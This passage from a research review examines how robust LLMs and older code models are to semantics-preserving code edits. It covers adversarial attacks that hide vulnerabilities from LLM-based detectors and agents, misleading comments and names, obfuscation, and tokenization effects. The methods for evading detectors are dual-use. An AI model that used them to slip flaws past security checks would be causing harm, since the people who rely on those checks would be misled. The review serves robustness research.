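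In *EaTVul*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) use a source model, a BiLSTM trained to detect vulnerabilities. BiLSTMs are an older type of network, from the same generation as seq2seq. They identify the words in safe functions that matter most to the model's predictions and ask ChatGPT to write short pieces of dead code containing them. A genetic algorithm then chooses which pieces to insert.

With three pieces of code inserted, EaTVul hid 83% to 87% of the flaws from CodeBERT and 85% to 88% from CodeGen-2B, depending on the dataset. These figures cover only the 20 most vulnerable test cases in each dataset. Liu and colleagues call both models LLMs, but CodeBERT is far too small by the usual standard. CodeGen-2B is large enough, with two billion parameters, though they attacked it as a trained detector. They used ChatGPT to write the attack but didn't test the attack on ChatGPT or any other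 prompted LLM.

EaTVul isn't a clean test of transfer either, because its genetic algorithm selects pieces of dead code by how well they fool the target. Liu and colleagues found that, on the 20 most vulnerable cases, the genetic algorithm succeeded 79.8% of the time, compared with 45.4% for random selection from the same collection. This difference shows how much the selection step helps, but not how much the BiLSTM contributed, because both versions use words that the BiLSTM picked out. Measuring its contribution would require dead code that ChatGPT wrote without those words.

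In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also ran an early attack, designed by Srikant and colleagues for seq2seq, against LineVul, a CodeBERT-class detector. With edits at eight sites, the attack hid roughly 59% to 64% of the flaws, depending on the type. If they computed the edits on LineVul itself, as the method normally requires, this result is evidence for (b) in models one generation after seq2seq.

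Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shield broken*, extend direct attacks to closed LLMs, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4. Their attack needs only the detector's answer, not its confidence, and uses the similarity between versions of the code to estimate which statements matter. They report that it clearly outperforms earlier attacks with the same restriction. The abstract gives only one success rate, 49.0% against LineVul, where DIP reached about 20%. This again tests (b), because the search uses each detector's own answers.

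Rewritten code can also fool detectors that work as agents, exploring a whole program and running parts of it. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that four such agents, including Claude Code and Codex, detected 52% to 61% fewer flaws after automated changes that left the programs passing all their tests.

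## How much do current LLMs lose when code is rewritten without changing what it does?

If LLMs rely on names and other surface cues as the small models do (claim (c)), edits that preserve a program's behaviour should lower their accuracy even when nobody has optimised those edits against a model. The drop varies widely between models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TREAT* that misleading comments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting a program's output by about a fifth but didn't lower GPT-5's.

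Most of these studies report accuracy on all programs instead of an attack success rate (ASR). Random changes in the answers should largely cancel out in accuracy, so a clear drop after an edit is probably due to the edit.

The newest models in these studies date from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3 and Claude Opus 4.5) and 2026 (Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B). Developers have released stronger models since.

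### When is a name good evidence?

Suppose a model has to suggest a name for this function:

```python
def f(a, b):
    return a * b
```

A good name would be `area` if the parameters were called `width` and `height`, but `total_cost` if they were called `price` and `quantity`. Both versions do the same thing, so only the parameter names show which answer is right. A model that changes its answer when those names change is using the best evidence available, as a programmer would.

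Renaming a function's parameters to `x1` and `x2` doesn't change what the program does, but it removes information about what the function is for, and nobody could then recover the original function name. A test that accepts only the original name will still count any other answer as an error.

Predicting the function's output is different. For the inputs 3 and 4, the answer is 12 whatever the parameters are called. If "code" means the program without its names, the difference is:

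P(output | code, input, names) = P(output | code, input)

P(purpose | code, names) ≠ P(purpose | code)

So a drop in performance after renaming clearly indicates a weakness when the task is predicting output, but not necessarily when it is naming or summarising code. Both code2vec and GPT-4o did much worse at these tasks without meaningful names, partly because those names were evidence of what the code did. But code2vec was wrong to name a sorting method `contains`, because the loops and swaps that make it a sorting method were still there.

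Other tasks fall in between. A program's names don't affect whether it can write past the end of a buffer, but if it calls a function named `check_length` whose body the model can't see, the name is the only evidence of what that function does. Relying on the name is reasonable if the code is trusted, but risky if an attacker may have chosen it. A translation has to reproduce the program's behaviour, so names matter mainly for readability. An agent repairing a large program has good reason to search the code for words from the bug report.

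It also matters whether an edit removes a helpful name or adds a misleading one. A reader can usually tell what a function called `sort` does without tracing its loops. Removing the name tests whether a model can work out what the function does from the code alone, while substituting a false name tests whether the model checks names against the code.

### Drops of up to 70 points

In an output prediction test, an LLM is given a function and an input and must predict the result without running the code. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska gave nine LLMs this task in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025). They used 479 LiveCodeBench questions about programs people wrote for coding contests, and 800 short functions that CodeLlama generated for CRUXEval.

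One function starts with a set containing only the number 1, adds numbers until the set has `n` elements, and returns their sum. For `n = 1`, the loop never runs and the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, explained that the loop runs once and answered 3. It corrected itself when told the answer was wrong. SemCoder, another small model trained on code, was right the first time. Both models failed when the variable `arr` was renamed to `eAJMfVcq`.

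The full test used five kinds of edit, one at a time. The researchers checked that the altered programs still gave the right outputs. Most models had up to five attempts at each question and got a message after each wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs whose output the models predicted correctly.

| Edit | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
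| None | 97.1 | 100.0 | 50.5 | 62.6 |
| A name replaced by random letters | 98.5 | 68.1 | 54.7 | 76.6 |
| Comparison mirrored (`a < b` to `b > a`) | 81.0 | 76.0 | 44.1 | 58.5 |
| `if` and `else` branches swapped | 78.3 | 71.4 | 33.2 | 50.7 |
| `for` loop turned into `while` loop | 72.4 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 49.1 |
| Last rounds of a loop written out separately | 29.0 | 29.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile and that larger models or more training on code won't solve the problem. The figures in the last row are the most striking, but this is probably because many programs have no suitable loop whose last rounds can be written out. The paper doesn't state how many programs each edit could be applied to, or whether the rest count as failures. If only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and the percentages are shares of all programs, a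 perfect model would score about 30%.

The scores across models suggest that most of the programs were missing from the test of this edit. All nine LLMs, from the weakest to the strongest, kept between 24% and 33% of their original LiveCodeBench score and between 25% and 32% of their original CRUXEval score. If the edit were confusing the models, they would be unlikely to all lose such a similar share, given how much their abilities differ. Programs could also be missing from the tests of the other structural edits, since not every program has an `else` branch or a `for` loop.

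After renaming, Gemini-3's accuracy fell from 100% to 68.1%. A lack of renamed versions for some programs can't explain this drop. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 98.5% of the programs after renaming, so almost all of them must have had a renamed version. On CRUXEval, Gemini-3's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 66.2% after renaming, while GPT-5.2's rose from 86.0% to 87.0%.

Even so, the new names may not be the whole reason. These two models scored 77% and 86% on unaltered CRUXEval functions, which is surprisingly low given that the older and smaller o3-mini scored about 98% on the same functions in another study. Something in the set-up, such as the five-minute limit or the way the models had to answer, may have lowered their scores.

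Most of the other models improved after renaming, Qwen2.5-Coder by 14 points, though random letters shouldn't make a program easier to follow. The researchers made up to two versions of each program, so if one right answer was enough, the models had up to twice as many chances as with the original. The extra chances could explain the gains, and they could also hide a small loss.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

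An LLM can also predict the right output by luck. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts check the explanation behind every correct answer on the original LiveCodeBench programs. Three of them labelled each explanation independently, without knowing which model had written it. An explanation counted as sound if it correctly described how the program got from the input to the output.

| Model | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
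|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 55.1% |
| Mistral | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma | 44.7% |
| GraniteCode | 43.1% |
| SemCoder | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% |
| Gemini-3 | 0.2% |

Some answers with flawed reasoning may have been right by chance, because the question had only two possible answers. For example, CodeGemma correctly predicted `False` for a function that checks whether a word is an acronym, but misdescribed how the function reaches that result.

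Accuracy therefore overstates how well the small models follow a program, but it hardly does so for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out that both models came out after LiveCodeBench, so they may have been trained on its programs. That could help explain their near-perfect scores, though memorizing an answer wouldn't automatically produce a correct step-by-step explanation. The experts didn't label explanations for the altered programs, so we can't tell whether the reasoning also stays correct after the edits.

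### Removed names, dead code and false comments

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, used the same two collections but edited the programs much more heavily. They replaced every name with a placeholder such as `Var_1`, rewrote conditions in a roundabout form, and added dead code, including branches that never run and functions that nothing calls. They also had GPT-4o write text that contradicts the code, checked that it was false, and added it as comments, print statements or a plausible but wrong hint about the result. They didn't optimise any of the edits against a particular model, though they designed the false text to mislead.

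The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for 17 LLMs that had to answer immediately. On unaltered code, their accuracy ranged from about 35% to 74%.

| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All names replaced | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Conditions rewritten | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Dead code added | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| All three of these edits | −13.2 | −15.5 |
| False comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
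| False print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| Wrong hints | −7.1 | −17.8 |

Rewriting the conditions lowered scores by less than two points, so not all unfamiliar code makes these LLMs perform much worse. This edit also serves as a rough control for the other edits.

Replacing the names lowered scores more than three times as much on LiveCodeBench as on CRUXEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, lost 16.8 points on LiveCodeBench but only 1.7 on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to function names. CRUXEval's functions are all called `f`, while LiveCodeBench has names like `minimumPossibleSum`, from which a model can infer what the program should compute. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so function names may not explain the whole gap.

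These losses fit claim (c), because names have no bearing on a program's output. They are much smaller than the losses on tasks where names provide useful evidence. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points on CRUXEval and 9.6 on LiveCodeBench, compared with almost 29 when summarising classes without meaningful names. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the 29-point loss could well come from removing that evidence.

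False text lowered accuracy more than missing names did. To test whether the LLMs were treating the comments as part of the question, Lam and colleagues told three of them to ignore comments. This made almost no difference when the models answered immediately. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 67.8% to 39.7% with false comments, and was 41.8% with the instruction added. Letting the models reason step by step before answering reduced most of the losses but did not eliminate them.

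In a reversed version of the task, where the LLM sees the output and has to find an input that produces it, false comments slightly raised average accuracy. Many different inputs can be correct, and the comments sometimes led the model to a simple one that happened to work. A higher score on altered code therefore doesn't always mean that the model understood it.

Gao and colleagues used the same kinds of edit to test newer models on different programs, taken from the practice sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. They hid the function names from the start. The scores are consistent with a sample of 208 programs. Changes are given as percentages of the original accuracy. All models except GPT-4o could reason before answering.

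| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Names, conditions and dead code | False comments | False print statements | Wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −0.5% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −8.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −2.5% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |
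| GPT-4o | 73.1% | −12.5% | −21.1% | −28.3% | −21.1% |

Gao and colleagues report an average loss of 14.1% over 16 models, but GPT-5's score never changed by more than one program, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by at most four. Their statement that all models get substantially worse therefore doesn't fit their results for GPT-5, and claim (c) doesn't hold for either model on programs like these.

Both models got nearly all of the programs right, so the programs may be too easy to reveal a smaller weakness. Someone who can easily trace a short function doesn't need the names in it, but might rely on them in a program of several thousand lines.

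The results also show that a model can rely on one cue but not another. Renaming and dead code barely affected o4-mini, but false comments reduced its accuracy by more than a tenth, which a test of renaming alone would have missed.

### Misleading names in security checks

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested whether similar cues affect vulnerability detection. They gave six LLMs 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in C, and the same number in C++. Some edits gave vulnerable functions names that suggested they were safe, or the reverse. Others gave variables alarming names, added a risky library function but used it safely, or added a security check that didn't fix the flaw.

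False function names and useless security checks misled most of the models, while alarming variable names generally had little effect. Function names seemed to matter most in CodeCrash too. Developers often use them to describe what a whole piece of code does, so an LLM may have learned to give them more weight.

Averaged over the edits, accuracy fell by 4.4% of its original value for GPT-4o, 13.2% for o3, 14.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell by 6.1% for UniXcoder, a CodeBERT-class model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. Three of the four LLMs therefore lost more accuracy than UniXcoder, which is older and much smaller. But UniXcoder had the advantage of being trained on the collection that the test functions came from, and was more accurate before the edits, with an F1 of about 0.85 compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the LLMs.

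Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that a model's robustness can vary by task. It lost almost nothing in output prediction but more than any other model in judging whether code is safe. Judging safety often involves guessing what unseen code does, so names are more likely to influence the answer than when tracing a short program, which has one definite answer.

### Translating altered code

Translation tests whether an LLM can write correct code from an altered original. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied obfuscated code, meaning code that companies have rewritten to make it hard to copy or analyse. Seven LLMs translated 164 short programs from each of four languages into Python, and the researchers ran tests on the translations.

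Two of the five kinds of obfuscation replace names, one adds branches that never run, and one removes comments and spacing. The fifth, CodeCipher, learns its changes with the help of a language model. The percentages of correct translations below combine all five.

| Model | Original code | Obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% |
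| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% |

The two best models did about as well on obfuscated code as on the original. Failures caused by obfuscation were evidently rare, but in one, GPT-4.1 mistranslated a binary search after the variables `low`, `high` and `mid` were renamed `a`, `b` and `c`. It set the loop condition incorrectly, but got it right when the original names were restored.

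Wen and colleagues break down their results by kind of obfuscation only for Java. The seven models averaged 54.1% on the original programs, 58.2% and 56.6% with the two kinds of renaming, and 59.9% with dead branches. Only CodeCipher lowered the average, to 53.7%. These results show no sign that names or dead code matter, but two features of the test make it a weak one.

First, the problems come from HumanEval, a well-known collection in which each function has a written description. The LLMs received this description, where available, along with the code, and their instructions included the Python function's name, so they could often have written the function without understanding the obfuscated version. Many of them had probably also seen HumanEval solutions in training.

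Second, the scores depend on more than how well a model understands code. CodeLlama-70B did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter version, and Wen and colleagues suspect this is because it wrote too many explanations and alternative solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B improved by 13 points on obfuscated code, which is hard to explain as better understanding. This model reasons at length, and the 2,500-token limit may sometimes have cut it off before it answered.

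Wu and colleagues tested how well LLMs translate programs after edits to their structure, such as replacing one type of loop with another or rewriting a condition. The share of correct translations from Java to Python fell from 89.1% to 83.9% for GPT-4o, from 86.2% to 79.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 85.2% to 73.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results cover 200 programs and are averaged over five ways of writing the prompt. The losses of 5 to 11 points are larger than GPT-4.1's in the obfuscation study, perhaps because the LLMs in this test had no description to rely on.

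In the other direction, Python to Java, Qwen3 had the largest loss, falling from 55.8% to 38.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute its poor results mainly to formatting. Qwen3 often didn't write the Java method in the form the test software expected, even though the translation itself may have been right.

The paper concludes that LLMs are more robust than older transformers such as CodeT5 and UniXcoder, which lost a larger share of their correct translations under the same edits. This is plausible, but the older models' figures came from earlier papers, and those models weren't rerun on the 200 programs used to test the LLMs.

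A second comparison, on translation between Java and C#, is less convincing. It uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. When the researchers rearranged the source code by listing the parts of its syntax tree in a different order, the older models' average score fell from 79.0 to 13.3, a loss of 83%. GPT-4o's fell from 28.5 to 10.2, a loss of 64%. GPT-4o looks more robust because it started lower, but it still scored below the older models on the rearranged code. It started lower because it hadn't been trained on this dataset and so hadn't learned to imitate its reference translations.

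Some edits in this second test also delete parts of the program, which changes what it does. Renaming identifiers in the function's signature had less effect, lowering BLEU by 10% for the older models and by 10% to 29% for the LLMs. If the reference translation kept the original names, even a perfect translation of the renamed program would have scored lower.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Random Perturbation Attacks on LLMs for Code Generation*, made smaller edits, such as changes to capital letters and spacing, in coding tasks for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Combining several kinds of edit was only marginally more effective overall than using one, although some combinations worked particularly well. Their abstract gives no figures. In CodeCrash, by contrast, changing names, rewriting conditions and adding dead code together lowered scores by 14.0 points on average, slightly more than the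 sum of their separate effects (12.7). The two results may differ only because the studies made edits of different sizes.

### Coding agents on rewritten repositories

Coding agents have to navigate a whole repository (all of a project's files). *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such agents fix real bugs after random edits to the surrounding code. The study combined four LLMs with two agent designs, the simple mini-SWE agent and the more complex OpenCode, which can delegate parts of the work to helper agents.

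The 54 tasks came from the standard benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved each of them at least once. For each task, the researchers made 20 altered versions of the repository, each with three of 14 kinds of edit, such as renaming variables, rewriting loops, adding dead code and splitting text into pieces. The edits always covered the files that the agent needed to change and typically affected about 7% of all lines. The tests that decided whether the bug was fixed stayed the same.

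Each agent worked on every altered version once and on the original repository 20 times. The repeated runs on the original show how much the results vary by themselves, which Zhang and colleagues' test of seq2seq attacks didn't measure. The loss on a task is

Δ = share of original runs that fixed the bug − share of altered runs that fixed it

Agents fixed fewer bugs after the edits in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent design and collection. The loss was statistically significant in six of them. The largest average loss was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The other three models lost only about 0.3 points on average in the same setting.

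These effects are small compared with those in output prediction, even though the edits changed thousands of places in some repositories. An agent can check its understanding by running the code, which an LLM answering a single question can't do. Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, since an attacker who used the agent's responses to choose the edits could do more damage.

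The loss also depended on the agent design. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 with OpenCode, the most. MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE agent and only 0.5 with OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 had the largest loss of all with mini-SWE agent but the smallest of the four models with OpenCode. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because ten of the 16 changes weren't significant. But a team choosing a model for its robustness can't assume the result will hold with a different agent.

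On average, OpenCode lost more points than mini-SWE agent on both SWE-bench Verified (1.9 versus 1.3) and SWE-bench Pro (3.7 versus 1.9).

Three of the 26 SWE-bench Pro tasks accounted for about two thirds of Opus 4.5's 6.7-point loss, and on one of them its success rate fell by 50 points. Some tasks became easier, but with only 20 runs per version, most results for single tasks are too uncertain to interpret.

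The edits also made successful repairs more expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, their cost rose in all eight combinations, by 4% to 23%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 9% to 13% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent. The agents often read more text at each step, which suggests that they could still interpret the altered code but that doing so took more effort.

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 of the agents' work logs to see what went wrong. In one, Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the bug report and found several unused strings that the researchers had planted. The search was sensible, since words from a bug report often lead to the right file. In another, a test failed and Kimi K2.5 attributed the failure to a piece of text that the researchers had split in two, then submitted its faulty repair without looking further.

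On one task, MiniMax M2.5 avoided the problem by searching the repository's history, finding that the latest change had made the code harder to read, and restoring the earlier version before fixing the bug.

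## What do architecture, scale and training change?

LLMs differ from the small models in vocabulary, structure, training and size, and many can reason before answering. Any of these differences could affect robustness, but most comparisons can't separate them. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same altered programs to seq2seq and GPT-4, nearly everything differed at once:

| | seq2seq | GPT-4 |
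|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Fixed list of words | Pieces of words |
| Structure | Recurrent network | Transformer |
| Training | Naming Python functions | General text and code, then following instructions |
| Size | Millions of parameters | Not public, but far larger |
| Task in the test | Generate a name | Pick one of 500 names, after a few examples |

GPT-4's lower attack success rate (ASR) could be due to any of the factors in these rows. CodeLlama and StarCoder gave very different results in the HABITAT experiment, and that difference also has several possible causes. Both are transformers for code, but their developers used different training data, vocabularies and model sizes. A useful comparison would change one property and keep the others fixed.

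### From whole names to pieces of names

Programmers constantly invent new names. Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, counted 11.6 million different words in over 13,000 Java projects. Even so, 42% of the different words in a set of test projects didn't occur in the training projects, and 79% were missing from a more practical list of the 75,000 most common words. A model with a fixed list typically replaces every missing word with the same "unknown" marker.

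LLMs avoid this by using subwords. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Common words end up as one piece, while rare ones remain in several. In the Java collection, 10,000 merges were enough to represent every word. A misspelled name became `in`, `cul`, `ded` and `template`, so its last part was still recognisable.

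The variable name `sortedLst` shows the difference:

- code2vec treats it as a single symbol, unrelated to `sortedList`. If the name didn't occur in training, the model can't represent it.
- code2seq splits it into `sorted` and `lst` and adds up their vectors. It keeps only the 190,000 most common words, so a rarer abbreviation than `lst` could still be unknown.
- Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, splits it into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, and processes the pieces in order.

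Splitting names into subwords should make an LLM less dependent on having seen a name before, but it also gives an attacker more options. Any string consists of pieces the model has learned something about, whereas a name outside code2vec's vocabulary can only hide information.

Subwords also make an LLM sensitive to spelling conventions. If a programmer writes `sorted_lst` instead, Llama 3 receives `sorted` and `lst`, while code2seq should get the same two words as before.

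*TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) tested this sensitivity on nine LLMs with 24 edits that changed only the style of names or the spaces between symbols. The LLMs had to fix, summarise or translate short programs. On average, a naming edit changed 9.3% of the results from right to wrong or wrong to right, and a spacing edit changed 8.3%. Gains and losses largely cancelled out, so no edit lowered the nine models' average accuracy by more than 2.9 percentage points. In one example, adding a space before `factorial` turned a wrong translation into a correct one, because the model then received the word whole instead of as `factor` and `ial`.

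Li and colleagues tested whether the splitting itself mattered by comparing programs in which the edit changed how at least one name was split with programs in which it changed none. For the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model, naming edits changed 10.6% of the results in the first group and 6.6% in the second. The other two large models showed similar gaps. This supports the idea that splitting matters, but programs with many names are more likely to fall into the first group and may be harder anyway.

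The large Qwen model's internal vectors suggest why most results stayed the same. In the first layer, the vectors for the original and edited versions had almost nothing in common. By the middle layers, they were usually much more similar, even though the two versions were split into different tokens. For a few spacing edits, the vectors remained quite different.

Vocabulary can also affect how well attacks transfer between models. According to Li and colleagues, even models from the same family often share less than half of their vocabulary, as with Llama 3 and Llama 4. If text is optimised token by token on one model, another model may therefore split it into different tokens. Models that share a vocabulary avoid this problem, which may be one reason optimised comments transferred so well between the two Qwen2.5-Coder models in the vulnerability tests.

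### How an extra line enters code2seq and an LLM

code2seq turns each sampled path through the syntax tree into a vector zᵢ, which combines the nodes along the path with the names at its two ends. To start generating the function's name, it takes a plain average of the k path vectors:

h₀ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / k

For each word t of the name, it then computes a weighted average:

cₜ = αₜ₁z₁ + αₜ₂z₂ + … + αₜₖzₖ

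The weights α add up to 1 and depend on the word the model is about to generate. This mechanism, called attention, lets the model give more weight to the most relevant paths.

Suppose a method's syntax tree has 20 leaves. Every pair of leaves defines a path, so there are 190 paths, and code2seq can use all of them because it samples up to 200. An attacker now inserts the unused declaration `int total = 0;`. This adds three leaves (`int`, `total` and `0`) and brings the number of paths to 253, of which 63 start or end in the new line. A sample of 200 will contain about 50 of these and only about 150 of the original 190. A quarter of the starting average then comes from paths that involve dead code. (In practice, code2seq ignores very long paths, so the share could be higher or lower.)

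An LLM receives the same declaration as about five extra tokens, and the rest of the program remains in the input. Like code2seq, it uses attention, but over tokens and in many successive layers. In most LLMs, each token can draw on all earlier tokens, so later layers can combine information from different parts of the program, including the fact that nothing uses `total` again. code2seq encodes each path separately, so no single path vector can contain this information.

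Inserted code should therefore harm code2seq more than seq2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a single edit affects several paths, which might explain why retraining on attacked programs helped code2seq less than seq2seq. But their results for individual edits are mixed. The table shows the F1 points each model lost on the smallest Java dataset.

| Edit | seq2seq, random word | seq2seq, chosen word | code2seq, random word | code2seq, chosen word |
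|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch that never runs | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Try-catch block | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Parameter renamed | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

Print statements harmed code2seq more than seq2seq, but branches that never run harmed code2seq less, even though each branch contained an unused declaration like the one above.

The transformer design doesn't guarantee robustness either. The small transformer that Zhou and colleagues attacked lost more than two thirds of its BLEU score. Alon and colleagues trained a 169-million-parameter transformer on code2seq's naming task, and it was less accurate than code2seq, with an F1 of 48.1 compared with 59.2 on the largest dataset. So if LLMs are more robust than code2seq, the change of architecture is unlikely to be the whole reason.

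### What code2vec and code2seq learned

The code2seq model depends much more on names than on paths, even though using paths was its main innovation. In a test by Alon and colleagues, removing the nodes along the paths lowered its F1 from 53.2 to 48.5, while removing the names and other leaf values lowered it to 26.1.

*Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned* looks for the parts of a method that are enough to produce a prediction. Yu Wang and Ke Wang deleted statements from methods in the training data, keeping the parameters, until they found the smallest set for which the model still predicted the same name. This set usually had no more than two statements and contained, on average, 18% to 24% of the method's tokens, depending on the model and dataset.

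For example, code2seq correctly named a method `saveBitmapToFile`. The method's most distinctive step is a call to `compress`, which writes the image to the file. The model predicted the same name without that call, as long as the method still contained a message such as "save to file failed". The message had to be part of a method call, and storing similar text in a variable changed the prediction. The name still didn't change when the researchers surrounded the remaining statements with unrelated code, including geometry calculations.

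The study concludes that both models rely on small, local patterns instead of what the whole method does. The unrelated code is good evidence for this, but the deletions alone are weaker evidence, because a programmer who saw an image among the parameters and a message about saving to a file might well suggest `saveBitmapToFile` too. The models may also have memorised some of the method names, which were in the training data, so they could behave differently on new code.

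Attacks that edited these statements first needed two to four attempts on average to change a prediction, compared with 12 to 23 for an earlier method that tried edits throughout the program. The same deletion test would work on an LLM, because the test needs only the model's answers. If an LLM gave the same answer after unrelated code replaced most of the program, that would be direct evidence for claim (c), that LLMs rely on surface cues as the small models do.

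### Training on one task or on many

A model that learns only to name functions benefits from any word that helps predict the name, even if the word is unrelated to what the code does. LLMs learn from a much wider range of text and code. Public code includes programs with poor names and obfuscated programs whose names reveal nothing. To predict the next token in such a program, a model has to use other evidence. This should make it rely less on names, but it probably still uses them, because they are very useful for predicting the next token in ordinary code.

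The evidence for this effect is indirect. Alon and colleagues suggested training code2vec on a mixture of good and hidden names, but left this for future work. Srikant and colleagues found that a seq2seq model trained on masked names was about as easy to fool as the original, although the masked-name model could still rely on other words.

How often a spacing style occurs in public code is a poor guide to how well LLMs handle it. Li and colleagues expected LLMs to have more trouble with styles that are rare on GitHub, a major source of training code. A space between two empty brackets, which occurs about 0.1% as often as the usual form, did have one of the largest effects. But a space after a dot had a similarly large effect, although it is much more common (16% as often as the usual form in Java and 38% in Python).

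A proper test would need two versions of the same LLM, one trained with obfuscated code and one without. Training both would be expensive, but comparing existing models wouldn't isolate the effect of the obfuscated code because their training differs in many other ways.

### Larger models in the same family

Size is easier to test because developers often release the same model in several sizes. Li and colleagues compared three sizes in each of three model families. The table shows the share of results that changed in either direction.

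| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Naming edits | Spacing edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3, 8, 70) | 11.5%, 10.7%, 9.4% | 10.2%, 11.0%, 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5, 7, 32) | 7.7%, 8.0%, 8.3% | 7.1%, 8.9%, 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3, 6.7, 33) | 9.9%, 9.0%, 9.0% | 8.4%, 8.7%, 6.3% |

In every family, the largest models were significantly less sensitive to spacing than the smaller ones. The differences weren't significant for naming edits, which are closer to the early attacks. In the Qwen family, naming edits changed slightly more of the largest model's results than the smallest's, although the largest has about 20 times as many parameters.

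An ASR could give a different impression of the same data. The large Qwen model solved about 73% of the tasks before the edits and the small one about 37%. If half of the changes after naming edits were from right to wrong, the small model lost about 10% of its correct answers and the large one about 6%. The large model would then appear much more robust, mainly because it started with more correct answers. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a more accurate model can have a lower ASR even when edits don't change fewer of its answers.

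Older models show no clear benefit from size either. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) misspelled function names in coding tasks, for example by swapping letters. On average across Java, C++ and JavaScript, InCoder with 1 billion parameters then failed 51% of the tasks it had solved before, and InCoder with 6 billion failed 49%. For CodeGen, the figures were 46% with 2 billion parameters and 47% with 6 billion. These models solved only 2% to 15% of the original tasks, so the percentages are based on very few programs.

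In the vulnerability tests by Sun and colleagues, names computed on a larger source model transferred better. This result concerns the strength of the attack, not the robustness of larger targets. GPT-5 was far more robust than GPT-4o in predicting outputs, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, and the two also differ in training and reasoning.

### Reasoning before the answer

A model that works through a program step by step can write down the value of each variable and compare it with what a name or comment suggests. This should help most when the question has a definite answer, as in output prediction. But a misleading comment stays in the input while the model reasons, so it can influence every step.

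CodeCrash offers the best same-model comparison. Lam and colleagues asked LLMs to predict the output of code, either immediately or after reasoning. On altered code, the models lost an average of 23.2% of their accuracy when they answered immediately and 13.8% when they reasoned first, so reasoning removed about 40% of the loss. Differences in size or training can't explain the improvement, because the same models answered both ways.

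Lam and colleagues report that models trained specifically to reason used two to three times as many tokens when the code was altered, and became less confident in their answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B sometimes produced more than 12,000 redundant tokens after being given a wrong hint about the program's result. The researchers attribute such failures to the way these models check their own reasoning. A model that finds a contradiction between the hint and the code may keep rechecking without settling on either.

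Long reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a model is confused. In an example from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), Qwen3-32B used 7,430 tokens of reasoning to write a correct 12-line program, even though nobody had tried to mislead it. Reasoning length is evidence of confusion only when compared with the length for the same question without the hint.

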